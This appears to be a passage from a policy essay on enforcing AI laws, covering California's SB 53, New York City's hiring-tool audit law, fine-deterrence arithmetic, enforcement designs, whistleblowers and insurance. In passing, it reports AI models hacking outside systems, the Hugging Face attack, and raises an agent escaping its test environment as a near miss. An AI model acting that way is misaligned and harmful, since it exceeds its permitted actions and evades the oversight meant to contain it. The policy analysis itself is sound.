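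In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 over the model GPT-5.3 Codex. Its founder called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose its own safety plan and mainly requires honesty about that plan. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September the group alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). A watchdog can catch this kind of breach because the promise is public and anyone can see that the document is missing, but it could not discover that a company had run a test badly.

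### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when a government requires audits but has weak means of enforcing the requirement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says enforcement began on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that about five months later, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for signs of compliance and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices telling applicants about a hiring tool from 13 (3%).

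The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have put the report where the students did not find it. Many could have decided that the law did not apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people.

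Suppose two employers buy the same tool. The first interviews the 20 applicants with the highest scores. The second gives the score 30% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 40%. The first employer needs an audit and the second does not, even if the tool keeps the same people from getting interviews. Outsiders can't see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether its use of the tool requires an audit.

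*Null Compliance* takes its title from the difficulty of identifying violations. When outsiders cannot tell whether the law applies to an employer, a missing audit does not show that the employer broke it. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. The city also keeps no central collection of audit reports.

The employers' discretion may also have distorted the published results. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Suppose that 1,000 employers each use one hiring tool, and 600 of the tools have ratios above 0.8. If 10% of those 600 employers publish an audit but only 2% of the other 400 do, 60 of the 68 published audits will be above 0.8. That is about 88%, compared with 60% of all the tools. A foreign regulator who compared New York's published audits with those of a city where every employer had to publish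 could wrongly conclude that New York's tools were fairer.

Employers also had a reason to stay silent. Publishing a poor ratio could help someone sue them under federal discrimination law, where damages can be much larger than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 a day. The law relied on complaints and gave the agency no power to look for breaches itself, according to *Null Compliance*. But applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if they don't know it rejected them.

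*Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, found the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches that the city had missed, while the city had found only one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

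*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) adds that the agency handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and reviewed the bias audits poorly. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better complaint handling will help, but employers will still decide whether the law covers them.

A simple remedy would be to make every large employer file a short yearly statement saying whether it uses a hiring tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. Inspectors could then check a random sample and punish false statements. The EU's AI Act works partly this way. A provider that thinks its hiring tool is not high-risk must record its reasons. National authorities can demand the record, reclassify the tool, and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

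### How large must a fine be?

Suppose a company would save *B* by skipping a duty, has a probability *p* of being caught, and would then pay a fine *F*. If it cares only about money, breaking the rule pays unless

*p* × *F* > *B*, or *F* > *B* / *p*.

If skipping the duty saves $5 million and the chance of being caught is 20%, the fine must exceed 5 / 0.2 = $25 million. The figure depends heavily on how well the regulator detects breaches:

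| Chance of being caught | Fine needed to outweigh a saving of $5 million |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than $100 million |
| 20% | More than $25 million |
| 50% | More than $10 million |
| 100% | More than $5 million |

The American state laws limit a single fine to $1 million or $3 million, which would be too small even if the state caught every offender. With a 20% chance of detection, a $1 million fine deters only breaches that save the offender less than $200,000. California's limit applies to each violation, so the total could be much larger if a court counted every model or every false statement separately. The court would have to count at least 26 violations for the total to exceed $25 million.

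The EU's 3% limit on fines grows with a company's revenue, reaching $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. A $1 million fine would be 0.005% of that developer's revenue, like a $3 fine for someone who earns $60,000 a year. The EU's limit may still be too low for smaller developers, since 3% reaches $25 million only at about $833 million in revenue.

Fixed limits on fines let companies predict the cost of a mistake, and a judge may be more willing to impose a moderate fine than an enormous one. Worldwide turnover is a crude basis for fining a company like Google, which earns most of its revenue outside AI, because a late safety report could in theory cost it billions. The regulator would probably ask for much less, and the company will base its decision on the fine it expects, not the legal maximum. A better law might have a modest fixed fine for late paperwork and a turnover-based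 one for hiding a dangerous test result.

Mistaken accusations weaken deterrence because companies that obey the rule can still be fined. Suppose breaking the rule is worth $5 million to a company, and auditors catch 20% of violators but also wrongly accuse 5% of companies that obey. Breaking the rule then raises the risk of a fine by only 15 percentage points, so the fine must exceed $5 million / 0.15 ≈ $33 million to deter violations. A country with unreliable auditors therefore needs larger fines to get the same effect, and will impose more of them on innocent companies.

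Making offenders repay what they saved lowers the extra fine needed to deter violations. If a company saves $5 million by breaking the rules and has a 20% chance of being caught, it keeps the savings 80% of the time, so the extra fine need only exceed (0.8 × 5) / 0.2 = $20 million.

Halting sales can be a stronger threat than a fine. If a model earns $10 million a day, a 30-day halt costs its developer $300 million, and even a 2% chance of that outweighs a saving of $5 million. But a halt also hurts the hospitals and firms that use the model, so a regulator may hesitate to order one, and developers may doubt that it will. Smaller measures, such as blocking one dangerous feature or stopping sales to new customers, are easier to carry out and therefore more believable.

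The formula also helps explain the trouble with Local Law 144. The maximum fine for one violation lasting all year was $547,500. If all 17 breaches the city missed were real, it was catching about 6%, and an employer's expected fine was around $33,000. This is a rough estimate from a small review, but an employer could easily have expected an audit and the risk of a lawsuit to cost more than the fine.

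### Four ways to organise enforcement

A government can inspect companies itself, make them disclose information that it then verifies, license private firms to do the checking, or let the industry police itself. Most countries will probably combine two or more of these designs.

Direct inspection by government officials avoids the problem of companies paying their own auditors. Officials can also compel a company to hand over evidence, while a private auditor usually depends on a contract to get it. Critics usually object that governments can't hire enough experts. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the AI Office's new powers took effect.

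For frontier models, a staff of 36 may be more useful than it seems. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half staff for eleven weeks. If the EU's unit did nothing else, it could carry out more than 50 reviews of that size a year, and there are far fewer frontier developers than that. It could not monitor them all continuously, and it would be far too small to cover thousands of hiring tools, which is one reason the EU leaves those to national authorities. A more basic objection is that officials answer to politicians, and a government that sees its leading developer as a national asset may not want to find fault with it.

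SB 53 relies on disclosure with verification, or **"trust but verify"**. Developers design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and the state checks their claims. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that this suits a technology that changes quickly. Governments that set detailed rules too early may entrench bad ones, but waiting for certainty leaves people exposed. Disclosure gives governments evidence for better rules later. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives developers' risk reports.

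California's weakness is that it has little means of verifying anything. Ziosi and colleagues want the state to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure that officials hear about serious incidents. A law that punishes broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to testing every model for 12 dangers can be penalized for skipping any of them, while one that promises "appropriate testing" is hard to hold to its word. Minimum requirements for every safety plan would reduce this problem, but the government would then have to decide what good practice is.

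**Licensed private verifiers** can grow faster than a public agency and can pay experts more. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, describes steps towards licensing in two states. California's SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to set standards for verifiers, and AB 1405 creates a register and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI. Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators may consider in early 2027.

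The coalition also argues that verifiers would protect their reputations, citing the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after it approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But the collapse came after Enron's investors had lost their money, and auditors in Gujarat went on selling false readings for years. Losing a licence is a more direct threat, if the regulator is willing to carry it out. If a market has only three licensed firms, withdrawing one licence could leave developers unable to get their compulsory audits, so the regulator may forgive a bad auditor. Registers can also make it harder for countries to recognise each other's audits. A European auditor of a Californian developer might have to join California's register before its work counted there, even if the EU had already approved it.

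**Voluntary self-policing** is the quickest design to set up. The White House accord needed no vote in Congress and covered six important companies at once. Developers also know their own systems best and can change a safeguard in a day. Basu reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". But a moral obligation gives no one the power to demand documents or impose a fine. On the day the companies signed, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

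Voluntary promises can still have some legal force. Part of California's case is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, so a company that publicly promises an independent audit and never commissions one might face a similar claim. Such a claim requires a strong law against deceiving customers and an official willing to use it, so the same promise could be enforceable in some countries but not others.

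### Finding breaches between audits

If an annual audit finishes in March, auditors may not discover a failure in July until the following spring. Regulators need other sources of information in the meantime, and incident reports, employees and insurers are among the most useful.

**Incident reports** are fastest if the company knows what happened. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it did not learn of the Hugging Face attack until Hugging Face told it days later. No reporting deadline could have helped before then. A law can partly fix this by requiring companies to monitor their tests and letting victims report incidents directly.

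The threshold for reporting is just as important. SB 53 mostly covers cases that cause death or injury or show a much greater risk of catastrophe, and the state did not think the Hugging Face attack qualified. Even OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). 高 quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, as saying that EU officials learned of the attack from a company blog post.

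A lower threshold would include near misses, such as an agent that escapes from its test environment but damages nothing. Near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same faults. But if every report leads to a fine, companies have a reason not to look for incidents. Regulators could punish concealment much more heavily than the incident, and keep reports of harmless cases confidential. They should also be careful when comparing developers, because one that reports 80 incidents may have better monitoring than one that reports five.

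Illinois will require developers to disclose an incident within 24 hours, instead of the usual 72, if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Wilson Sonsini.

**Whistleblowers** can reveal what a company has deliberately hidden, including from its auditor. Suppose ten employees know that their company faked a safety test, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 80%. That increase would cut the fine needed to outweigh the $5 million saving in the earlier example from about $12.5 million to $6.2 million.

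Protection has much less effect if it covers only a few people. If two of the ten qualify and the rest stay at 5%, the total chance is only about 52%. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that California's law has this fault because late amendments narrowed who is eligible. It mainly protects employees whose job is handling critical safety risks, so an engineer who came across a faked test while doing other work might not qualify.

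Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem and send quarterly summaries to directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Employees can also call a hotline run by the attorney general. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions. The EU's AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with model providers. American employees may use it too, but the office can do little to protect them from being fired in the United States.

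Private insurers could have a financial reason to look for faults in AI systems. In the nineteenth century, American insurers began inspecting the steam boilers they covered because they had to pay when one exploded. An AI insurer could likewise demand tests before it offers cover, charge more after an incident and insist on seeing changes to the product.

Suppose an insurer covers a hiring tool's vendor for up to $10 million in discrimination claims and expects a 4% chance each year of paying the full amount. The expected cost is $400,000 a year. If a yearly inspection halves the risk, it saves the insurer $200,000, so the insurer would willingly pay $50,000 for it. Insurers could learn to price this risk because many similar tools exist and will lead to many claims over time.

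Frontier developers are harder to insure well. Insurers have few past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and an insurer that covers at most $500 million has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurance can also weaken deterrence if it pays a developer's fines, so governments should forbid such payments. They could also require insurers to tell the regulator when they cancel a developer's cover for safety reasons. Otherwise the developer could switch to a less careful insurer, and the regulator might never learn what the first one had found.
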